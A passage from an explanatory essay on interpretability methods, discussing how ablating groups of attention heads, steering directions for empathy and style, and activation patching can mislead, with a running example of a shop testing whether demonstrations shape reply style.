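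Disabling a group of heads can also give a misleading result, because opposing effects within the group may cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports that in three small Pythia models, some task-sensitive heads support the correct answer while others suppress it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one experiment, disabling the supporting heads lowered the log odds of the correct answer by 0.25, disabling the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and disabling both groups left them almost unchanged. If the shop disabled a group containing both heads that support a style and heads that suppress it, it might see no effect and wrongly conclude that those heads don't matter.

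No published study appears to have shown both halves of the pattern for style that a model picks up from demonstrations, so it is still an open question whether the model processes style and task information separately.

### Steering and normal use

If adding a "casual" direction to a model's internal state reliably produces more contractions, that proves the direction can affect style. The casual clerk's demonstrations might still affect it through a different mechanism.

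*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies directions in a model's internal state for three parts of empathy in a reply: acknowledging feelings, showing understanding and asking questions. Adding each direction raised the matching score in all three models tested. Telling a model to take on a persona also changed its empathy scores considerably, but the three directions together accounted for only about 3 per cent of the squared change that personas caused in the internal state at the layer studied.

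A low share is partly to be expected, because a persona changes many things besides empathy. But personas moved the model only slightly along the three directions even when the empathy scores changed a lot, so they seem to have changed those scores mostly in some other way. The directions also had overlapping effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction for asking questions raised the score for asking questions by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by 0.23. A direction for contractions might similarly make replies less polite or less detailed.

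A patch can even change the output as predicted by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can happen when the patched direction combines one component that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with another that could affect the output but normally hardly varies. The patch uses the difference in the first component to activate the second, although the model doesn't produce the behaviour that way without the patch.

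Opiełka and colleagues got their best results by multiplying their vectors by 10 or 15, which made them much stronger than what the selected heads normally contribute. Vectors that strong might produce effects that the model's ordinary processing never does.

The shop could test whether the demonstrations work through a casual direction. It would measure how far the two clerks' replies move the model's activations along that direction, then add a shift of the same size to a zero-shot prompt. It could also leave the demonstrations in the prompt and remove the shift along that direction. If the source contrast then falls from 2.0 to nearly zero while the replies still follow the clerks' rule, the model probably relies on that direction for style. If the contrast hardly changes, either the demonstrations affect style by another route or another part of the network has compensated.
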